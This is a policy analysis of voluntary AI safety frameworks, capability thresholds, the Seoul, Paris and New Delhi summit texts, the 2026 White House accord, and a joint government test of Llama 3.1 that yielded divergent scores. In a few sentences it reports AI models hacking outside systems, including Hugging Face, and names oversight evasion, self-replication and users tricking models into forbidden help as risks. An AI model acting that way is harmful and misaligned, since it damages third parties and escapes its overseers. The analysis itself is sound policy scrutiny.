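*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, also lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. This is sensible because tests in the field go out of date within months, but it means a company can loosen a threshold, explain why, and still keep the pledge.

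### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The idea behind the frameworks predates the summit. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, after working on it with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. Holden Karnofsky later described the general form as an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued, as Zhang and colleagues recount, that people can agree on such a rule without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive, because someone who thinks X is decades away gives up little by promising Y. Karnofsky also hoped that voluntary frameworks would serve as prototypes for regulation.

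The Seoul signatories were supposed to publish their thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025. An early, undated version of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names twelve companies with a published policy: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, still the same number as before, according to Zhang and colleagues. The eight that had not included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. Four other Seoul signatories, IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, are also missing from METR's early list.

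A 60% rate is respectable for a promise that nobody could enforce, and it compares well with what governments did about their own threshold plan. But it measures only whether a document exists. METR's list includes xAI's policy, then a draft, and OpenAI's, labelled a beta version. When the deadline arrived, some critics objected to disclaimers in the new frameworks that seemed to let a company abandon its limits if competitors were taking greater risks. They asked whether such a policy fulfils the Seoul pledge at all.

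The Chinese companies also work under domestic rules. Since August 2023 China has required providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessors mostly look at content, discrimination and reliability, and less at catastrophic risk. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, among them Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments through a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix what they find. In July 2025 five more companies signed an updated version, which calls for closer assessment of misuse "in frontier fields".

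The passages that Zhang and colleagues quote from these Chinese pledges concern assessment and repair rather than thresholds. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that studies AI safety in China, surveyed thirteen Chinese developers and found that only three had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not disclosed what it found. A company without a framework may still test its models, but nobody outside the company can tell what result would make it stop.

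### Biological weapons: one risk, several lines

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons, so they are a good case for comparison. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for weapons engineering that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for biological and chemical capabilities.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit developer, published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 and offered it as a template for other companies. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A "yellow line" is an early warning, and a developer whose model comes near it should add protections and oversight before continuing. A "red line" marks unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead to restrictions on further development or public release. One of the red lines for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful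 biological agents".

That phrase is as open to interpretation as the ministers' "meaningfully assist", so much depends on the test used. The Shanghai framework recommends two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI use a wider mix of question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, multi-step tasks that the model must carry out itself, and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other tools, such as a search engine.

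These methods can give conflicting results. A model might answer 85% of a set of expert questions on viruses, complete a third of the multi-step tasks, and help novices plan laboratory work only slightly better than a search engine does. Two companies acting in good faith could then disagree about its risk. One that ties its threshold to the questions might conclude that the model is dangerous, while one that relies on the uplift study might conclude that it adds little to what is already available.

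In May 2025, Anthropic was about to launch Claude Opus 4 and could not clearly rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and other weapons, at which its policy required stronger protections. It applied them as a precaution. The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), made it harder to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and harder for users to trick the model into giving forbidden help.

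This is probably the best evidence that a company's own threshold can change what it does. Anthropic also took the cautious approach of treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold because it could not rule that out. The threshold led Anthropic to add safeguards, which Anthropic itself judged sufficient, but it did not stop or obviously delay the release.

In these frameworks, governments mainly receive information. Early notice gives officials time to prepare but no veto. Anthropic committed to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need more than its basic level of security, and Google DeepMind committed to share information with "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a "critical capability level".

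### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and removed a commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, Zhang and colleagues report. The reasoning is that if one developer pauses while its rivals continue, the rivals will still develop the dangerous capability, and the developer that paused will have lost its influence over how that happens.

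METR's policy director saw the change as further evidence that society "is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI, and worried about the loss of "binary thresholds". A binary threshold sets one point at which a company has to decide whether to stop. Without one, each model can be slightly more dangerous than the last without any of them seeming to warrant a halt, which the director called a "frog-boiling effect".

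It is debatable whether the revision is compatible with the Seoul commitments, and they don't appoint anyone to decide. Anthropic had promised in them not to develop a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and giving up the pause looks like a retreat from that promise. But Anthropic published the change and its reasons, as signatories agreed to do when they alter their approach.

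Anthropic's reason is a serious one because it applies to every company in the same position. A company that keeps a pledge to stop puts itself at a disadvantage to competitors that have not made the same pledge or have set their thresholds higher. Rules that bind all developers would remove most of that disadvantage. The disadvantage is the strongest excuse for a company to weaken its threshold, and it is also an argument against letting companies set their own.

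Two American states have given the frameworks some legal force. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and what precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold. New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties from January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also builds on company frameworks.

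These laws add the consequence that the Seoul text lacks, at least for the developers they cover, but they still let each developer set its own threshold. A company that writes a strict framework therefore takes on a stricter legal duty than a competitor with a lax one, which gives companies a reason to write lax frameworks.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Governments have also collected voluntary promises from AI companies outside the summits. The White House obtained a set from American companies in 2023, and the Group of Seven drew up an international code of conduct for developers through its Hiroshima Process. The most recent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's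 name for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, and all six were already on METR's list of developers with a safety framework.

The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Each company is to use internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. It is also to have an internal team that deals with the risks it finds, outside auditors or evaluators who assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees the findings.

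Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. The participants disagreed about what they had agreed to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", so it can support either reading.

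The original document had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
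| End of December 2026 | Make public a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Bring "minimum internal standards" for the controls into effect |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

(The December list has SpaceX where the accord had xAI.)

Dates make it much easier to see whether a company has kept its word, and few declarations in this field include any. But these dates are undemanding. A company meets the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board meeting is only an aim. Because the "minimum internal standards" are internal, each company will decide what the minimum is. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report,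 one purpose of the controls is to ensure that models do not get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways".

The accord is strong roughly where the Seoul commitments are weak, and the other way round:

| Part of the pledge | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the risk | Severe risks, which each company specifies | Capabilities and alignment in general; models entering systems in unexpected ways |
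| Choose the test | Each company | Each company and its auditor |
| Fix the threshold | Each company, in a published framework | Each company sets minimum standards for its controls |
| State the response | Each company's own process; no development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold | An internal team addresses the risks |
| Check compliance | The company reports publicly | An outside auditor and a board committee |
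| Impose a consequence | None | None |

An audit's value depends on the standard the auditor applies and the auditor's freedom to report bad news. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore meet the commitment by hiring a firm that helped design the controls it is now checking, or by agreeing on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. The gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and stands to gain from stricter rules about who may perform them.

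If the two pledges worked together, an auditor could take the threshold in a company's framework, check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, and report whether the model exceeded the threshold. The dates agreed in December do not require this, and a company could hire its auditor to look at something else.

### Whether companies should be the ones to decide

The best argument for leaving thresholds to companies is that they know more about their models. They have full access to them, employ many of the people who understand them, and see how customers use them. Trump made a version of this argument after the September meeting, saying, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models."

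The other advantage is speed, since companies moved much faster than governments. Anthropic had a framework before the Bletchley summit, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one. Karnofsky's hope about prototypes has also come true to a fair extent, since lawmakers in California, New York and the EU borrowed the structure of the frameworks. Even Yoshua Bengio, who is concerned about AI risk, welcomed the Seoul commitments, but he said that formal regulation had to follow, Computer Weekly reported.

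Companies that set their own thresholds have a conflict of interest, and the sums involved are very large. In September 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Even honest people are under pressure when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because their company could lose its lead if it has. Jonas Schuett has argued that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially, so they need internal auditors.

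There is some evidence that the pressure has had effects. On the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings about security months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing of a model, and Duball adds that the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI had signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework with a threshold for cybersecurity. The news reports don't establish whether it broke that framework, but having one was evidently not enough to make executives heed their staff.

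The episode may have legal consequences, though not through any of the pledges. Courts can act after the harm, but only if somebody sues. A legal advocacy group and a law firm have brought a class action against OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer fraud law.

The companies' thresholds are also not comparable, which would be a problem even if every company were honest. A comparative study from Oxford found that published frameworks increasingly share a structure but often differ in their terms and in how specific they are. If one company announces that its model is below its biological threshold and another announces that its model is above its own, an outsider cannot conclude that the second model is more dangerous, because the second company may have set a stricter threshold. A government that wanted to respond to the riskiest model would not know which one it was, and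 a customer might avoid the more careful developer.

The argument from knowledge is also weaker than it looks in the case of weapons. Governments hold classified information about how people build them and who is trying to, which private developers mostly lack. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, makes this point about government expertise and sensitive data. Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments and has its own framework, and it now wants governments to test the most advanced models before release, with the testing "mandatory under the rule of law". Under its proposal, governments would build on the standards that companies have developed but keep authority over what is required. Microsoft also has an interest in this position, since a large company may find such rules easier to comply with than its smaller competitors do.

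Companies' knowledge and speed are good reasons for them to draft the thresholds and run many of the tests, but much weaker reasons to let them decide whether their own thresholds are right, their models fall below them, and their safeguards are good enough. Researchers have proposed ways to divide this work. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a particular use, as aircraft makers and nuclear operators do. Third parties could then review whether the developer had complied with its own framework. Both proposals would still need somebody with the authority to reject the developer's argument, and so far the companies have not promised to act on the findings of the reviewers they hire.

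## The Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 summits: wider agreement without thresholds

Ministers in Seoul had set the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 as the deadline for threshold proposals. France instead planned the event, which it named the AI Action Summit, around investment, culture, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, went further in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the focus of the series as shifting from the existential risks of frontier systems to the real-world impact of AI. Far more governments endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts than endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, but neither text contains a threshold.

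### What the Paris signatories agreed

The British government had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from 30 countries. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries came to Paris, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI and attract money to the French AI industry, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

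The governments that signed the Paris statement set six priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025): wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better-coordinated international governance. Some signatories launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories on AI and the job market.

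The Paris statement covers risk in one short paragraph. In it, the signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there" and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", which include problems such as disinformation. They call nothing else a risk, and they leave out both families of severe risk that ministers had named in Seoul.

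Elsewhere in the same statement, participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, which is stronger wording than the "note" they used for Seoul. The statement also leaves unclear whether "voluntary commitments" includes the ministers' plan to identify thresholds or only the companies' pledges. Either way, the signatories did not report on the plan, extend its deadline or drop it.

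The published list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. CSIS counts 61. China signed, although it had not joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Six of the 28 countries that adopted the Bletchley Declaration are not on the list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

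The British government said it agreed with much of the text. Its spokesperson said the statement offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", as the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. In a July letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris.

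The US government declined to give reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The nearest thing to an explanation is the vice president's summit speech. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, said he would talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He was still open to international rules, but wanted ones that would foster the technology rather than strangle it.

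Reports at the time suggested more specific objections. CSIS mentions the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *The Times* reported that Washington had insisted on a text without existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. If so, the organisers met at most one of the three demands, because the final text refers to both the environment and the UN. It is also unclear whether they left out existential risk to please the Americans, because Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the final text was identical to a draft the newsletter had leaked the week before.

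Britain asked for more substance on governance and security in the statement, while the Trump administration seems to have thought it already had too much on governance. Any change that satisfied one government would probably have made the statement less acceptable to the other.

Downing Street denied that it was following Washington and said that the decision was "about our own national interest". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what the government disagreed with in the statement. The British explanation looked weaker a year later, when Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which sets out no plan for global governance and refers to security only vaguely. Neither government cited the missing thresholds as a reason, although Britain had co-hosted the summit where they were promised.

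### The dispute over the Paris agenda

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to Davies in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. Amodei wanted the next one to focus on the risks of AI, keeping democracies in the lead and the economic changes ahead. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, read the leaked draft and called its omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The criticism most relevant to thresholds came from Transformer, which wrote that governments had promised in Seoul to develop them and that the Paris summit "ignored them entirely". The Paris statement does ignore the Seoul promise, although that promise was softer than Transformer's criticism suggests.

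Safety work did go on around the summit. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks that participants hastily organised in hotels around Paris, and a discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room of the main venue. According to CSIS, none of the companies that had kept their Seoul promise presented its framework at the official event. They showed new products on stage instead, so governments did not publicly examine the frameworks when they were due.

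Other critics were less concerned with frontier AI. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, thought the statement neglected harms that AI was already causing and unequal access to computing infrastructure. Jessica Galissaire of the French think tank Renaissance Numérique said that when so many countries draft a text together, they tend to settle on the "smallest common denominator". Galissaire thought the signatories had agreed only to keep talking about fundamental rights, but welcomed the planned energy observatory.

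The organisers had a reasonable case too. AI affects people in every country, and a small group led by rich governments has a weak claim to decide for everyone. For the many governments without a frontier developer, help with computing power, data and training matters more than pledges about testing, and the Paris signatories promised to "narrow the inequalities" in these areas. According to DW, Macron said in the closing speech that he wanted to cut red tape but that trustworthy AI needed rules.

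These are good reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but they don't explain why the threshold plan disappeared. One sentence asking officials to finish the work would have left room for everything else. However, CSIS observes that the larger number of countries made consensus much harder, and some of them might have objected even to that sentence.

### The New Delhi Declaration

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first in the series in a developing country. India opened it to the public, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. The full declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven parts, which correspond to what the hosts called the seven "Chakras" of the summit. In each part, governments express support for a goal and then acknowledge one or more voluntary initiatives:

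| Part | Initiative | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to AI | "take note of" it |
| Economic growth and social good | A shared collection of successful uses of AI | "take note of" it |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practice | "recognize the development of" it |
| Science | A network of research institutions | "take note of" it |
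| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | "take note of the development of" it |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a guide to workforce development | "take note of" them |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a guide to infrastructure | "recognize" the role of the first, "take note of" the second |

The text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, so a government can endorse it and then ignore every initiative in it without breaking even a political promise. The strongest verb is in the last paragraph, where governments "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

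Only the part on secure and trusted AI deals with the subject of the earlier summits. It opens by calling secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". The governments add that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They don't specify which aspects, so the phrase could refer to thieves stealing a model, criminals using one to attack a power grid, or something else. They also recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

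The collection of tools and benchmarks, called the Trusted AI Commons, could still be useful. A government without its own testing institute could adapt a test from the collection to local conditions. But it would have to decide for itself whether to run the test and what result would be bad enough to act on.

Negotiators had settled this wording before the summit began. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, nine days before leaders gathered. Its passage on security matches the final one word for word. The leaked Paris draft had also survived unchanged. In both cases, any bargaining was over before most participants arrived, so discussions at the summit had little chance of affecting the text. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said that people in New Delhi had talked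 about child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but only in the corridors (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

### American and Chinese endorsement

The declaration was the first main summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China endorsed. The United States endorsed it even though the leader of its delegation gave a speech rejecting most of what the summit series had been created to do. In that speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI", and argued that policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also advised other governments against joining international efforts that were "purely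 symbolic".

Brookings reads the endorsement as a sign that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That may be right, and it would matter for later declarations. But even a government that wants no international authority over AI could accept every line of the text, so the joint endorsement is weak evidence that the United States and China agree on which risks are serious.

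News reports give different numbers of endorsers, mainly because countries kept joining after the summit and because some totals include organisations. On 21 February, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two organisations, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (a UN agency). Three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported a total of 91. An undated list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) seems to date from between these two reports, when only Bangladesh had been added. The foreign ministry's list now also includes Colombia.

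| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total | Added since the previous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 | – |
| Between 21 and 24 February | 87 | 2 | 89 | Bangladesh |
| 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 | Costa Rica, Guatemala |
| Later, undated | 90 | 2 | 92 | Colombia |

All the Bletchley signatories except Nigeria and Turkey are on the latest list. So most of the governments that had described AI's potential for "catastrophic" harm in 2023 were still taking part, but they no longer mentioned that danger in the summit declarations.

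### The company commitments in New Delhi

On 19 February AI companies announced a separate pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

The companies pledge to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. They also pledge to work with governments on better tests of how well AI performs in under-represented languages and cultures. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that they keep "flexibility" in their choice of tools and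 methods for this second pledge.

The first part concerns economic change and has no direct connection with severe risk. The second has some connection, because a model that works well in English can fail people elsewhere. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. A health test for models that is merely translated from English might leave out the questions Indian patients ask. Testing in more languages could also reveal that a model refuses to help with a weapon in English but not in Hindi, but the companies didn't specifically promise to look for this.

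Bhatia and colleagues consider the commitment a real advance, but worry that it could become a "box-checking exercise". They want outsiders to run some of the tests, and they want companies to publish the results. Even with these changes, the pledge would have no threshold, so a bad result would not oblige a company to change anything.

All seven North American companies had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, as the list in AGORA shows, so they had already promised much more about severe risks. The New Delhi pledge added to those promises but did not replace them or address whether the companies had kept them. Russell, who had strongly criticized the Paris text, was kinder about this one. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," Russell told Nolan, adding that he hoped they would lead to binding agreements between governments.

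### The three government texts compared

Set next to the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the two later texts have many more signatories and much less about dangerous models:

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries and two organisations | 90 countries and two organisations |
| Risks named | Help with chemical and biological weapons; models evading human oversight | Risks to information integrity | None; "potential security aspects" |
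| Tests | Governments recognise a role in promoting external evaluations and list criteria for assessing risk | None; work on transparency will continue | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Thresholds | A plan to identify them with companies and others | None; the signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments | None |
| Follow-up | An ambition to develop proposals before the Paris summit | A list of later conferences, and UN work on a dialogue and a scientific panel | "Continued cooperation", with no date |

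The changes in the first two rows are related, because a test needs a risk to measure. Once governments had stopped naming weapons and loss of control, they had little left to agree to test for. The New Delhi text includes benchmarks again, but as an optional resource.

The last row matters most for accountability. The Seoul plan at least set a date. The Paris signatories named several events at which they would "follow up on our commitments", including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference in China, but they did not ask any of them to take over the threshold plan. The New Delhi signatories set no task that an outsider could check a year later.

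### Host-led agendas and the missing secretariat

No government announced that it was abandoning the Seoul plan, but nobody was responsible for putting it on the next agenda. The way the summits work made this likely. Each summit has a different host, which decides the subjects and most of the guest list, and no permanent staff keep a record of what earlier summits promised.

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that important work in progress could be neglected if the next host did not care about it, because each summit had largely followed its host's national priorities. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had helped negotiate the Seoul summit for Britain. They added that later hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in the safety of advanced AI. Britain, which had started the process, still had influence over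 the agenda six months later as co-host in Seoul, but it had no such role in Paris.

The UN scientific panel on AI offers a rough comparison. The Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to it, and it published its preliminary report in July 2026. That commitment had a permanent organisation behind it, but it was also much less controversial than thresholds, so the secretariat's support does not fully explain the panel's progress.

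Velasco and colleagues see real advantages in the loose arrangement. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a summit because they can shape it, and their involvement gives negotiators the leverage to win commitments. A formal organisation would need money and long negotiations, and its location could put some countries off. If the OECD ran it, for example, China would be outside the parent body. The authors therefore propose a fairly light structure:

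- **Two tracks.** A core group would deal only with advanced AI. Its potential members are fifteen countries, including the United States, China and India, and the European Union, with leading companies taking part, possibly as observers. A second track on public benefits would be open to many more countries, and the host would set its agenda.
- **A small standing team.** Some staff would stay on from one summit to the next, while each host would add its own people.
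- **Shared planning.** The previous, current and next hosts would work together, and a committee of core members would maintain an agenda covering several years.
- **Interim meetings.** Officials and experts would meet between annual summits to review progress on earlier commitments.
- **Earlier choice of hosts.** Countries would bid to host, with the role rotating between regions, and the core group would choose two years ahead.

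With such a structure, the threshold plan would probably have reached the Paris agenda, and governments would have had to adopt something, extend the deadline or admit failure. The structure could not have made them agree. The proposed core group includes China, which had not signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, and the United States, where a new administration had taken office three weeks before the summit. But an open failure would have been more informative than silence, because governments would have had to explain which thresholds they could not accept and why.

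Others doubted that the summits were worth repairing. Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against steering the Indian summit back towards the goals of Bletchley, arguing that combining extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth would produce weak results on all of them. Ó hÉigeartaigh preferred separate talks on the security of the most advanced models, partly because the Trump administration would find a narrow agenda easier to accept. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

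Brookings reports that Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland had about a year's notice, half of what Velasco and colleagues recommend. It will choose the agenda and the guests unless governments change the arrangement.

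## Joint testing by government institutes: how the same model gets different scores

Between summits, government testing institutes kept comparing their methods through the Network, which grew out of the Statement of Intent that leaders annexed to the Seoul Declaration. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had also signed the Statement of Intent, but the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would take the last place, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). China is not a member.

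Two competent teams can test the same model and disagree about whether it crosses a threshold. The Network's joint exercises are good evidence that this can easily happen.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), published at the network's launch, says that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. To make an assessment actionable, an institute could estimate risk against "tolerance levels or thresholds" and decide in advance which safeguards a given level of risk would lead to. However, the statement proposes no levels, and each member would "retain flexibility" to conduct and apply assessments as it saw fit.

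The United States was the Network's first chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *FACT SHEET* on the launch lists four priorities: research on AI safety, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing. Little joint work on interpreting test results has followed.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, which would build public trust and so help people adopt AI. The American member had also changed its name, from the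 AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The 2024 pilot: one model, three institutes

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, so all three had access to it. They used three public benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions: GSM8K, which tests school mathematics; SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the text; and MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. They knew that the first two were probably too easy to separate good models from one another, but their purpose was to find out how well three teams could run the same test.

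On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight solved problems and had it reason step by step before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight problems. But the model scored only 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 96.4% in the American test and 94.8% in the British one. The teams exchanged code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and the way a program extracted the final number from each answer. After they fixed both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

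Both faults can cause a model to be marked wrong on a question it can solve. If a model reaches its length limit in the middle of a calculation, it never states its result. If it writes "18 dollars" and the marking program expects only "18", the program may record a mistake. Singapore at first counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong, but only 3.8% after the corrections. So about six in ten of the apparent errors came from the test set-up.

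The differences on SQuAD2.0 were not due to a bug. The institutes had deliberately prompted the model in different ways to see how much it mattered. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's answer is correct) with recall (how much of the correct answer the model gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 90% precision and 60% recall, for example, has an F1 of 72%. The last column of the table applies an invented threshold of 80 to the scores that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published:

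| Institute | How it prompted the model | F1 score | Has the model reached 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No solved examples; step-by-step reasoning; detailed instructions refined for this test | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Yes |
| Singapore | Four solved examples; basic instructions | 77.5 | No |
| United Kingdom | No solved examples; basic instructions | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No |

### What an agreed threshold of 80 would require

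Suppose the three governments had promised to require extra safeguards before release for any model scoring 80 or more. Llama would need the safeguards in the United States but could be released without them in Britain and Singapore, even though no institute had made a mistake or broken the agreement. Rerunning the test would not remove the disagreement, because the margins of error are less than half a point and the American and British scores are 9.4 points apart. Reading comprehension is harmless, but a threshold for a dangerous capability would work the same way.

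Which score to use depends on what the threshold is for. If it marks what a determined person could get a model to do, the American score is the best evidence. A model can hardly score 82.7 on fresh questions without having the ability, but it may score 73.3 only because the prompts were poor. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation, and it matters most for dangerous capabilities, since an attacker can also spend a week improving a prompt. If the threshold is a minimum standard of reliability for ordinary users, who rarely refine their prompts, the British score may be more realistic.

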